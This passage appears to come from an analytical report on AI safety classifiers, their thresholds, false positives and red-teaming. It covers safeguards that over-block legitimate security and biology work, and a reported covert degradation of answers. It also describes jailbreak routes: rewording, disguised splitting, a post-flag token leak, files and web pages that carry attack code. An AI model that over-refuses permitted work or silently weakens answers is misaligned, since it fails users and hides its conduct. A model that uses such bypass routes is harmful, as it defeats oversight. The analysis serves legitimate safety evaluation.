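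### Delays and faults in live use

A probe requires very little arithmetic, but it can still slow a service down. If the system must withhold each token until the probe has scored it, any delay in scoring makes the user wait longer. With 64 simultaneous users, Reflection AI's probe reduced Beam's output by 4.8% when it shared a graphics processor with the model, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor cut the loss of output to 0.6% but required five processors instead of four.

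A provider can avoid most of the delay by letting the model continue generating while the probe runs separately. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents software that can run probes separately or inline. A separate probe adds no delay but may flag harmful text after the user has read it, while an inline probe can stop the response before the next token. The operator also has to decide what happens if an inline probe takes too long. The system can let the response continue unchecked, or stop it and refuse the request because of a technical fault.

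Faults in the surrounding software can let content reach users even after an accurate classifier has flagged it. While testing the 2025 prototype, Anthropic found that users could receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response. One tester's apparent universal jailbreak turned out to depend on this fault. A provider therefore needs to test the whole service, including the code that acts on a flag.

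Probes also add maintenance, because each one depends on the activations of one model. When Anthropic applied similar safeguards to Opus 4.8 for a public test, it could reuse the larger classifier but had to train a new probe on the same data. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that even routine changes, such as compressing a model or fine-tuning it slightly, could make a probe unreliable. A classifier that reads text is less vulnerable to this, since its input has the same form whichever model wrote it.

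### Classifiers that read the policy at run time

To change the rules a trained classifier applies, an operator has to produce new examples, retrain it and test it again. The operator can instead give a language model the written policy along with each exchange and use it to classify whether the exchange breaks the policy. The operator can then change the rules by editing the policy.

Any capable model can do this with suitable instructions, but some developers train models specifically for it. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) traces the approach to Llama Guard, which was trained on several sets of harm criteria and could then apply new ones. OpenAI extended the idea to models that reason before they answer, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which it released as a research preview in October 2025.

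This flexibility is attractive in cybersecurity, where rules such as Anthropic's uplift test need frequent revision. The operator of a policy-reading classifier could move a type of flaw to a looser category in an afternoon, though releasing the change without testing would still be unwise.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with three versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that worked from instructions. The trained classifiers blocked the most jailbreaks, added the fewest refusals and needed the least computation. Reflection AI's probe also did much better than general-purpose models at finding harmful chunks in agent sessions.

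General-purpose models did better than the probes on some unfamiliar material. When Alfano and colleagues tested single requests instead of long sessions, all three models separated harmful requests from harmless ones better than the probe did at low false-positive rates. In Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower overall error than the selected probe and missed far fewer attacks disguised as stories. None of these comparisons included gpt-oss-safeguard, so they don't show how well a model trained to read policies would perform.

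Such a model is hard to use on all traffic because it is expensive to run. It has to process the policy and the exchange, and it may also write out its reasoning before deciding. Providers can store the processed policy and reuse it, but every check still requires running a second language model.

A cascade could limit the cost by using a trained probe for the first check and a policy-reading model for the second. Loosening the rules of such a system would be easier than tightening them. If the provider starts to permit a task, the probe may keep escalating it, but the policy-reading model can clear it. The probe may never escalate a newly banned task, however, in which case the new rule will have no effect until somebody retrains the probe.

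Even loosening the rules could fail if the system combined scores as Anthropic's does. The probe contributes slightly more than half of the final score, so an outdated probe could make the system refuse a request that the new policy allows. The provider would have to give the policy-reading model the final decision or retrain the probe whenever the rules changed.

Written policies can also speed up retraining. Reflection AI's labelling model applied the company's policy through a series of questions, using several calls per chunk. That is too slow and expensive for live traffic but practical for preparing training data. After the policy changes, a provider could relabel its stored sessions the same way and train a new probe on the results, if those sessions include enough examples of what the new rule covers.

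## Setting the threshold and deciding what a flag does

A trained classifier only produces scores, so the provider has to choose the score that triggers a flag and decide what the system does next. These choices depend on each other, because a provider can reasonably flag more exchanges if each false flag does little damage.

### Deriving the threshold

Let q be the probability that an exchange is harmful, given everything the classifier has read. If the system lets the exchange through, the expected cost is q times the cost of a miss. If the system flags it, the expected cost is (1 − q) times the cost of a false positive. Flagging is therefore the better choice when:

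q × cost of a miss > (1 − q) × cost of a false positive

The value of q depends partly on the text and partly on p, the share of all requests that are harmful. The likelihood ratio measures what the text contributes. If a certain kind of request makes up 2% of harmful exchanges and 0.1% of harmless ones, its likelihood ratio is 20. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the two:

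q ÷ (1 − q) = likelihood ratio × p ÷ (1 − p)

Substituting this into the first formula gives the rule. The system should flag an exchange when:

likelihood ratio > (cost of a false positive ÷ cost of a miss) × (1 − p) ÷ p

Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and that missing one is 1,000 times as bad as a false positive. The cutoff is then 9,999 ÷ 1,000, or about 10, so the system should flag any exchange whose text is more than about ten times as likely to appear in harmful requests as in harmless ones.

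An exchange at this cutoff has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, so a provider that follows the rule will knowingly flag many requests that are almost certainly harmless.

With fallback, a user whose request is flagged still gets an answer, though from a weaker model. If that makes a false positive a fifth as harmful, the cutoff falls from about 10 to about 2, so a provider that adds fallback has a reason to flag more.

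The classifier's score differs from q because its training data usually contains a much larger share of harmful examples than live traffic does. If half the training examples were harmful and the scores were accurate for that mix, a score of s would correspond to a likelihood ratio of s ÷ (1 − s). A likelihood-ratio cutoff of 10 would then mean a score threshold of 0.91, and a cutoff of 2 would mean 0.67.

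The calculation is simple, but its inputs are largely guesswork. Nobody knows p exactly, because some harmful requests go unnoticed, and deciding how bad a miss would be means judging harms that may never happen. Small changes in either estimate can move the cutoff a lot.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Cost of a miss, in false positives | Cutoff for the likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
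| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 (the fallback example) | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 |

With a cutoff of 0.1, the system flags even exchanges that look more harmless than harmful. That is close to blocking a whole topic, as Anthropic did with biology on Fable 5. Anthropic defended the decision by arguing that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Its choice makes sense if a miss would do that much harm, but critics who expect less harm could apply the same rule and reach a much higher cutoff.

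### Why most flags can be false

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier can produce more false flags than true ones. Suppose a classifier checks a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 95% of the harmful exchanges and 0.05% of the harmless ones. The 0.05% comes from the refusal rate of Anthropic's redesigned weapons classifiers, and the other figures are invented.

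| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful (100)** | 95 | 5 |
| **Harmless (999,900)** | About 500 | About 999,400 |

Only 16% of the flags are correct. If each flag came from a different user, a provider that closed accounts after one flag would punish about five harmless users for every harmful one. A single flag is therefore weak grounds for a severe penalty, even if it is enough reason to withhold one answer.

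The large share of false flags doesn't mean that the threshold is too low. If a miss costs as much as 1,000 false positives, the five misses cost 5,000 units and the 500 false flags cost only 500. The provider should ask what the next group of flagged exchanges would contain if it lowered the threshold further. Here are three invented steps, each starting where the previous one ended:

| Step down | Extra harmful exchanges caught | Extra harmless exchanges flagged | Likelihood ratio of the group | Worth it if a flag means refusal? | Worth it if a flag means fallback? |
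|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 3,000 | 3.3 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 | No | No |

The second step prevents one miss, which avoids 1,000 units of harm. If flags trigger refusals, the step adds a burden of 3,000 units on harmless users, which outweighs the benefit. If flags trigger a fallback instead, each false flag is a fifth as burdensome, so the added burden is 600 units and the step is worth taking.

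### How false flags add up in long sessions

A rate that seems negligible for one exchange can become noticeable over a session. If each exchange has the same chance r of a false flag, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in n exchanges is:

1 − (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>

| Exchanges or tool calls | Chance of at least one false flag when r = 0.05% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 2.5% |
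| 200 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 39% |

A coding agent may make hundreds of calls on one task, so it needs a much lower rate of false flags per call, r, than a chat product to give its user the same experience. For only 5% of 1,000-call runs to contain a false flag, the provider would have to cut r to about 0.005%.

Real errors are correlated. An agent working on a network scanner will keep reading the same suspicious-looking code, while one working on a recipe website may never trigger a flag. False flags therefore affect fewer sessions than the formula suggests, but the same users keep getting them. The average false-flag rate across all customers can be very low even when security teams find the product barely usable.

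Long runs also make each flag more disruptive. Bricken and colleagues explain that once one turn in a conversation has fallen back, later turns go straight to the fallback model. A false flag on call 100 of a 1,000-call run could therefore send the remaining 900 calls to the weaker model.

### The safety margin

The rule above relies on harmful requests continuing to look the way they did when the provider measured them. Attackers try to make their requests look harmless by rewording them, so a provider may set the threshold lower than the rule suggests and accept the additional flags as a safety margin.

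Suppose an undisguised request for an exploit scores 0.95 and a jailbreak lowers the score to 0.7. With a threshold of 0.9, the jailbreak works. With a threshold of 0.6, the system still flags the request, but it also flags a developer's harmless request that scores 0.65.

Anthropic describes the margin similarly. A minor jailbreak may let through a request that would normally fall inside the margin, but the attacker gains little because such requests are probably harmless. The attacker has to move the score much further to reach the behaviour that Anthropic most wants to block. A universal jailbreak may do that, so the margin offers much less protection against one.

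For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. A request had to look very clearly safe to get through, and Anthropic says the margin overlapped considerably with low-risk dual use, such as scanning public systems. The company knew this would frustrate users but wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available. In the month before launch, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. For the biology classifier, it estimated that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

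This was a reasonable way to launch early, but it put part of the burden of unfinished safeguards on security professionals and biologists. It also gave the company less reason to finish the safeguards quickly, since most customers rarely noticed the problem. Competition probably put some pressure on the company, because frustrated defenders could switch to another model.

A provider can widen the margin without changing its written rules. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, has the same cyber policy as Opus 5. But Anthropic gave the newer model a "temporarily wider safety margin" because of its greater abilities, while the company worked to reduce false positives. Opus 5.5 could therefore block a request that Opus 5 allowed.

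### What testers found on Fable 5

The launch figure, fewer than 5% of sessions with a fallback, counts every fallback, including correct ones and those on biology, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false positive. Most sessions probably had nothing to do with security or biology, so the figure is a poor guide to the rate for users in those fields.

Independent testers triggered the safeguards more often. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

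The safeguards intervened on about 35% of tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for agents. The system labelled science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and switched models partway through.

These tests contain far more specialist questions than ordinary traffic, so their figures don't contradict Anthropic's. The figures also aren't false-positive rates, because Anthropic intended to block almost all biology at the time. But they do show that an average over all users reveals little about particular groups.

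The tests also show how much fallback can reduce the disruption from a flag. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with fallback and 55.56% when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure. Opus 4.8 therefore correctly answered about 38% of the questions, and a user would have lost almost nothing from the switch.

The loss was larger on long tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the Agents' Last Exam tasks that it completed alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on those that Opus 4.8 partly or wholly took over. If both groups of tasks were equally difficult, fallback reduced the number of successes by about 23%, close to the one-fifth assumed in the earlier example. This is only a rough check, because the two groups probably differed in difficulty.

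### False positives since the launch

Anthropic has since reduced flags by rewriting rules, improving classifiers and moving thresholds. Even after the August 2026 update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, it still expected some very low-risk requests to fall inside the margin.

Anthropic had also made the remaining biology flags less disruptive for users without changing the classifier. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company began sending biology requests blocked on Fable 5 to Opus 5 instead of the weaker Opus 4.8. Blocked cyber requests still went to Opus 4.8.

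Anthropic expected the cyber classifiers to intervene about 85% less often on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that safeguards triggered on 5% of a coding benchmark with Opus 5, compared with 42% with Fable 5 and 0% with OpenAI's Sol. Opus 5's rules allow users to search source code for vulnerabilities, so part of the drop from Fable 5 comes from a looser policy rather than better detection. The comparison with Sol does not measure how many harmful requests each company's safeguards would miss.

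The September release of Fable 5.1 brought a similar change. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports the result both as 60% fewer false positives and as about 60% fewer cyber interventions per Claude Code session. These measures differ because Fable 5.1 is allowed to search for software vulnerabilities, and some of the searches that Fable 5 blocked were correctly flagged under its rules. Allowing them reduces interventions without correcting any errors, so the interventions figure is safer to use.

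Early testing of Fable 5.2 found about 60% fewer cyber blocks than on Fable 5.1. If this reduction and the earlier one from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 measured the same thing, Fable 5.2 would produce about 16% as many cyber blocks as Fable 5 did. But the starting point includes the stricter classifier that Anthropic introduced after the June bypass, which flagged more harmless coding, so part of the improvement only reverses that increase.

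Cybersecurity still seems to be the weakest area. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers all three Fable versions, tells users to expect "high fallback rates" even on routine security tasks. It lists biology, distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train another one) and frontier AI development, but not cybersecurity, as the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026.

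The safeguards also cover more models than they did in June. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sonnet 5.5 is the first Sonnet model to have cyber safeguards of this kind. Fewer flags per session on Fable therefore don't necessarily mean fewer flags across all of Anthropic's customers.

Individual complaints are anecdotes that give some idea of the remaining errors but cannot establish their rate. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026) describes a cyber flag from Opus 5.5 during a Claude Code session with no offensive purpose. Van de Meer had also triggered flags several times while tracing a crash in FreeBSD, an operating system. According to the flag notice, the safeguards can flag work unrelated to cybersecurity. Even so, van de Meer supports the restriction and would have been more worried without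 it.

The published figures omit the share of harmless security requests that each model flags. The reductions are all relative to an earlier version, so the share still flagged after a 60% drop could be small or large.

### What the system can do after a flag

Stopping the output, refusing, falling back and logging have different effects on a legitimate user and on an attacker.

| Response | What happens | Main advantage | Main drawback |
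|---|---|---|---|
| **Stopping the output** | The system cuts off a response that has become harmful | It can act on harm that was not visible in the prompt | The user may already have read the useful part |
| **Refusing with a reason** | The user gets no answer but learns which safeguard blocked it | The user can rephrase the request or seek access | An attacker learns which safeguard to work on |
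| **Visible fallback** | A weaker model answers, and a notice names the switch | A harmless user still gets help | The weaker model may also help an attacker |
| **Logging for review** | The answer goes through, and the provider examines it later | It interrupts nobody and can reveal patterns across requests | It cannot take back a harmful answer |

A system can both stop a response and hand it to another model. When a classifier stops a Fable 5 response partway through, Anthropic's API can pass the partial response to a fallback model, which continues from there. The user keeps any text already received, so the classifier still has to act early to prevent harm.

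In Anthropic's own apps, fallback is on by default. A label shows which model answered, and the user can return to the original model. If the user has turned fallback off, a flag pauses the conversation instead, and the user can either edit the message or send it to a weaker model.

Developers who use the programming interface have to request fallback explicitly. Without it, a blocked request returns a success code, so software that checks only for errors may treat an empty answer as a real one. Bricken and colleagues also warn that retry buttons and similar features often build their own requests and can leave out the fallback setting.

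#### Different thresholds for different responses

The earlier rule treated a flag as if it prevented all of the harm. A more general version uses the harm that the response actually prevents:

cutoff = (cost to a harmless user ÷ harm prevented if the exchange is harmful) × (1 − p) ÷ p

Suppose again that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, that a refusal does 1 unit of harm to a harmless user, and that a miss does 1,000. Fallback does 0.2 units of harm to a harmless user and prevents 90% of the harm from a harmful request. Logging does 0.01 units, mainly through lost privacy and reviewers' time, and prevents 10% of the harm from a harmful request by helping the provider stop later ones.

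Logging then becomes worthwhile at a likelihood ratio of about 1. Moving from logging to fallback adds 0.19 units of burden for a harmless user and prevents another 800 units of harm, so it becomes worthwhile at a ratio of about 2.4. Moving from fallback to refusal adds another 0.8 units of burden but prevents only another 100 units of harm, so the ratio has to reach about 80.

These invented figures suggest a graduated system that logs mildly suspicious exchanges, sends more suspicious ones to a weaker model and refuses only the clearest cases. The right response also depends on what the weaker model can do. If Opus 4.8 could provide the same dangerous help as Fable 5, switching to it would not prevent harm, though the attacker would also have gained nothing by using Fable 5 instead.

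Anthropic already varies its response by category. It now blocks attempts to extract a Fable model's reasoning, with no fallback, but sends most requests flagged for cyber or biology to a weaker model. The company also charges for some blocked requests to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. It applies the charge to biology, distillation and frontier AI development, where false positives are rarest, but not to cyber requests blocked before any output, because that would charge many more legitimate users for the classifier's mistakes.

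#### What logging costs

Users don't notice logging, but it requires the provider to keep their data. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic required 30-day retention of all traffic on the model. It said the records would help it detect attacks spread over many requests and find false positives. It promised to log any human access to the data and not to train new models on it.

Some organisations did not accept those terms. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a system that stores the records on the customer's own cloud infrastructure and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the model without data retention.

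### Hidden degradation of answers

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that flagged requests without notifying users. When the system detected work on frontier AI development, such as building infrastructure to train large models, the model still answered, but less effectively. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the system card's list of methods, which included changing the prompt, adjusting the model's activations and fine-tuning a small part of the model.

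Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers build powerful systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but they would not stop the people most willing to break them. The company estimated that the safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because users can probe a visible one. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can have a narrower target, which let the company ship quickly with very few false positives. An attacker who gets a poor answer doesn't know whether to try another wording.

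The objections began within hours of the launch on June 9. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models who writes Interconnects, argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is "categorically misaligned". He accepted Anthropic's right to restrict the model and asked why AI research had no classifier like those for other topics.

Other critics focused on Anthropic's power and motives. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who objected that Anthropic could use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

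Anthropic reversed the policy within about two days. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged cyber and biology requests did. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Lambert welcomed the quick change but thought it did not fully restore trust. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction on AI development altogether.

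The critics had the better case against hiding the safeguard, whatever one thinks of the restriction itself. A hidden false positive can do much more harm than a refusal, because a researcher who doesn't know that an answer was deliberately weakened may build on it for weeks instead of switching to another tool. The 0.03% figure is also misleading about the burden, because the affected traffic would have come mainly from people who build AI systems.

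Secrecy also makes errors harder to correct, since users cannot report a flag they don't know about. Testers who don't know about a flag cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model's ability or the safeguard.

Anthropic's argument about speed was plausible in June, but the advantage seems to have been temporary. By September, Anthropic listed frontier AI development among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, even though the safeguard had become visible. The restriction covers a narrow set of tasks, such as designing AI chips. Flagged requests on Fable now go to Opus 5.

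A provider has a stronger case for keeping a flag secret when it only logs the exchange, provided it tells users in general terms that it monitors their use. Logging doesn't change the answer, so an attacker can't use the answer to work out what triggers a flag.

### Flags caused by files

The classifiers also check what the model reads, so an old exploit in a project folder can cause a flag even if the user asked only for a spelling correction.

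If the classifier ignored files, an intruder could easily get around it by putting the harmful request in a text file and asking the agent to follow it. The classifier could instead give less weight to files that the agent has only read, but an agent that repairs an exploit also has to read it first.

Such a flag can be hard to clear because the file's contents stay in the conversation. Anthropic suggests editing the previous message before retrying, but this may not help if the agent opens the same file again. Starting a new session and keeping the agent away from that file is more likely to work.

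Developers can also limit the effect of a block by giving risky files to a separate agent. Only the agent that triggers the block moves to a weaker model, so the others can continue on Fable. However, the separate agent might quote the suspicious code in its report and trigger a flag for the agent that reads it.

An attacker could also trigger this fallback deliberately by hiding a few lines of attack code on a web page. A visiting agent might then switch to a weaker model, which could be easier to deceive. The sandbox and permission rules described earlier help here because they apply whichever model is running.

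### Appeals and what they can correct

According to Anthropic's help pages, a user whose request is blocked can edit the message, send it to a weaker model, or report a mistaken block through a feedback button. People who regularly do legitimate security work can apply for looser safeguards on some models. Anthropic says the feedback helps it narrow the safeguards, but sending feedback does not release the blocked answer.

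That may be acceptable for one spelling correction, but it is a poor solution for somebody handling an attack in progress. Faster human review would help when the classifier has misread the text, but a reviewer who sees only the exchange couldn't tell who owns the login service either.

Anthropic is also adjusting its safeguards on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 to factor in "account trust signals". Such information changes p in the threshold rule. If an account belongs to a group in which only 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, the cutoff in the first example rises from about 10 to about 100. The same text could then trigger a flag for one user but not for another.

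User reports are a biased guide to setting the threshold. People complain about false positives, but an intruder who receives a working exploit won't report the miss. A provider that relied mainly on complaints would keep loosening its safeguards and see only the benefits.

Reviewing random samples helps find false positives but rarely finds misses. In the example of a million exchanges, the classifier let through about 999,400, of which five were harmful. A reviewer who read 10,000 of those at random would have about a 5% chance of finding any of the five. Providers therefore have to look for misses by attacking their own safeguards and paying others to do the same.

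## Testing the safeguards and repairing them after a bypass

Red-teaming, or paying people to attack a safeguard, uncovers misses that ordinary traffic doesn't reveal. Deciding what counts as a successful attack is difficult, because a jailbreak may produce an answer too vague to help anyone, and disguising a question often makes the model worse at answering it. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks that split a question into pieces and disguised the response, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the GPQA Diamond science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and to 49% under the other.

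### How the 2025 programme worked

Sharma and colleagues therefore compared the answers that testers extracted with those of an unguarded model. Their programme, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, worked like this:

1. The team wrote ten forbidden questions, choosing ones whose answers would not themselves be dangerous to reveal.
2. A model without refusal training answered them, and the team used a language model to turn those answers into a checklist of key facts for each question.
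3. Testers looked for a single jailbreak that would get the guarded model to answer all ten, and submitted the results.
4. A language model scored each submitted answer against the checklist. An answer passed if it earned at least half of the unguarded model's average score.
5. Payment rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000 per submission.

Anthropic recruited the testers through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part. The central estimate of their testing time was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, but it may be too high because it relies partly on hours that testers reported themselves. The usual description, "over 3,000 hours", reflects the low end of that interval.

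The testers had some advantages over real attackers. They knew how the system worked, and for most of the programme they could learn which of their answers had passed and try again. Somebody without expert knowledge who was trying to build a weapon would struggle to tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake.

None of the 113 submissions got the model to answer all ten questions, even when answers needed only half the detail of the unguarded model's. Nine got answers to more than six. When the team required full detail, no submission got answers to more than five, and the most successful tester reached six by combining several submissions. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on the software fault described earlier, which let through up to 128 tokens after a flag. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

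#### What the testers exploited

The most successful testers mainly exploited the grading. Some reworded a question until it sounded harmless, and others got the model to write very long answers that scored points through their length. Sharma and colleagues believe many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggest, so in this respect the results understate how well the safeguards worked.

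Other features of the programme made the safeguards look better than they were. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which no provider could accept in a product. Testers needed only half the full detail to earn their money, so they had little reason to develop an attack further. A different set of ten questions could also have given a noticeably different result, because only four submissions answered the hardest question at half detail, while more than 30 answered the easiest.

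The team also replayed a random tenth of the testers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards.

| System | Share of prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model without refusal training | About 16% |
| Model with refusal training | About 14% |
| The same model with an input classifier | 2% |
| The same model with input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The success rate was low even without safeguards because testers had often changed their questions so much that the answers no longer matched the checklist. Refusal training made little difference to the success rate, and the classifiers stopped most of the prompts that got past it. But the testers had written the prompts to get past a model that already had refusal training, so the table probably understates how well that training works against less determined users.

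#### Why the programme paid for universal jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak is most valuable to an attacker who needs help with many steps. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to estimate how much protection remains when the attacker doesn't have one. Their most successful tester answered six questions in ten, so they assume a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. They also assume the steps are independent. The chance of getting detailed answers for every step is then 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or 0.6%, for a ten-step process and 0.004% for a twenty-step one.

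The reasoning is less reassuring for cybersecurity. An intruder who already knows how to break into systems may need only one exploit, so a classifier can resist every universal jailbreak and still let through the one answer the intruder needs. The programme also tested a chatbot with preset questions, whereas a coding agent can try an attack, read the error message and try again. This gives an intruder a much better way to check answers than a weapon-maker has.

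### How robust the redesigned classifiers are

For the redesigned systems, Cunningham and colleagues kept the same basic method but used eight questions. They counted a serious vulnerability whenever an attack drew answers to more than five of the eight with half the detail of the unguarded model's answers. They divided the number of these vulnerabilities by the number of attempts to get a rate. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each rate.

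| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade of a small and a larger classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined (production system) | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

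The intervals assume that discoveries follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. If testers should find λ vulnerabilities on average, the chance of finding exactly k is:

P(k) = e<sup>−λ</sup> λ<sup>k</sup> ÷ k!

For the production system, k was 1. The lower limit is the value of λ at which finding one or more would happen only 2.5% of the time:

1 − e<sup>−λ</sup> = 0.025, so λ ≈ 0.025

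The upper limit is the value at which finding one or none would happen only 2.5% of the time:

e<sup>−λ</sup> (1 + λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 5.57

Dividing both by 198 gives the limits per thousand attempts, about 0.0001 and 0.028. The upper limit is more than 200 times the lower one and higher than the rate measured for the oldest system.

#### Reading the ranking

Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the production system, compared with about 3.7 expected at the old system's rate. The new system may be more robust, but both counts are uncertain. If the two systems were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 15% of the time.

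Pooling the three newer systems gives stronger evidence. Together they had 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old system. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. All three newer systems judge a response together with its prompt, so the data moderately support that change. They provide almost no basis for ranking the three newer systems.

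Even these calculations are too generous, because they treat attempts as independent. Testers made the 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or about 114 an hour, so many were probably small variations on one idea. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments when it tested the cascade, and the systems guarded different Claude models. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the difference in models matters much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

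A success rate per attempt can also make a safeguard sound stronger than it is. Only one attack succeeded in 198,000 attempts, but it took 30 hours to discover, which is less than a working week for one person. That attack did not get answers to all eight questions. Four attacks on the old system did, after an average of 27 hours' work each. Only one did so on the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

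#### Experts outside the bounty

No bounty participant found an attack on the cascade that answered all eight questions at half detail. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using substantial effort and automated tools.

This result shows the limits of a bounty, which measures how well a safeguard resists the people the bounty attracts, for the money it offers. A well-funded attacker may do better. The production system had a slightly lower discovery rate than the cascade, but the cascade's bounty result did not predict what the experts would find. The lower rate is therefore weak evidence that the production system could withstand the same experts.

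### Tests that compare companies

Anthropic ran both of these programmes on its own systems. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release, has since compared several companies' models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, while Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

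For some purposes, the effort a bypass takes is a better measure than a discovery rate, because it can be compared with what an attacker stands to gain. It also shows the limits of one company's safeguards, which mainly protect abilities that no model with weaker safeguards has. An attacker who only needed the abilities of Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had no reason in July to spend a week trying to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

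The security company Gray Swan uses another measure, the chance that a single attempt to bypass a model's safeguards succeeds. In early December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put this chance on chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 50 times against GPT-6.2 Astra would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once.

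That 1.4% is not comparable with the production system's rate of one in 198,000. Cunningham and colleagues counted only attacks that got the model to answer most of a set of questions, and their attempts included everything a tester typed while looking for such an attack. Gray Swan tests with attacks drawn from public competitions, and many of those attacks have presumably worked on some model before.

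Fallback also makes testing harder for outsiders. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, professional evaluators could not readily tell in June whether Fable 5 or a weaker model had answered them, and one benchmark, ProgramBench, triggered fallback every time. A red-teamer has to check which model produced each response, or they might count a harmful answer from Opus 4.8 as a jailbreak of Fable 5.

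### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Cyber safeguards received their most public test in June 2026. Before Fable 5 launched, the US government, the UK's AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's teams had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. The US government soon learned of the Amazon report described earlier, in which researchers had got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities and demonstrate one exploit. On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

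Anthropic said that the letter didn't specify the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. As the company understood it, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Such a request is hard for a classifier to block because developers make it every day.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon and training the new classifier. The weaker models that matched Fable 5's results in Anthropic's tests included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. On June 26, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and Anthropic restored access worldwide on July 1.

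#### Whether the withdrawal was justified

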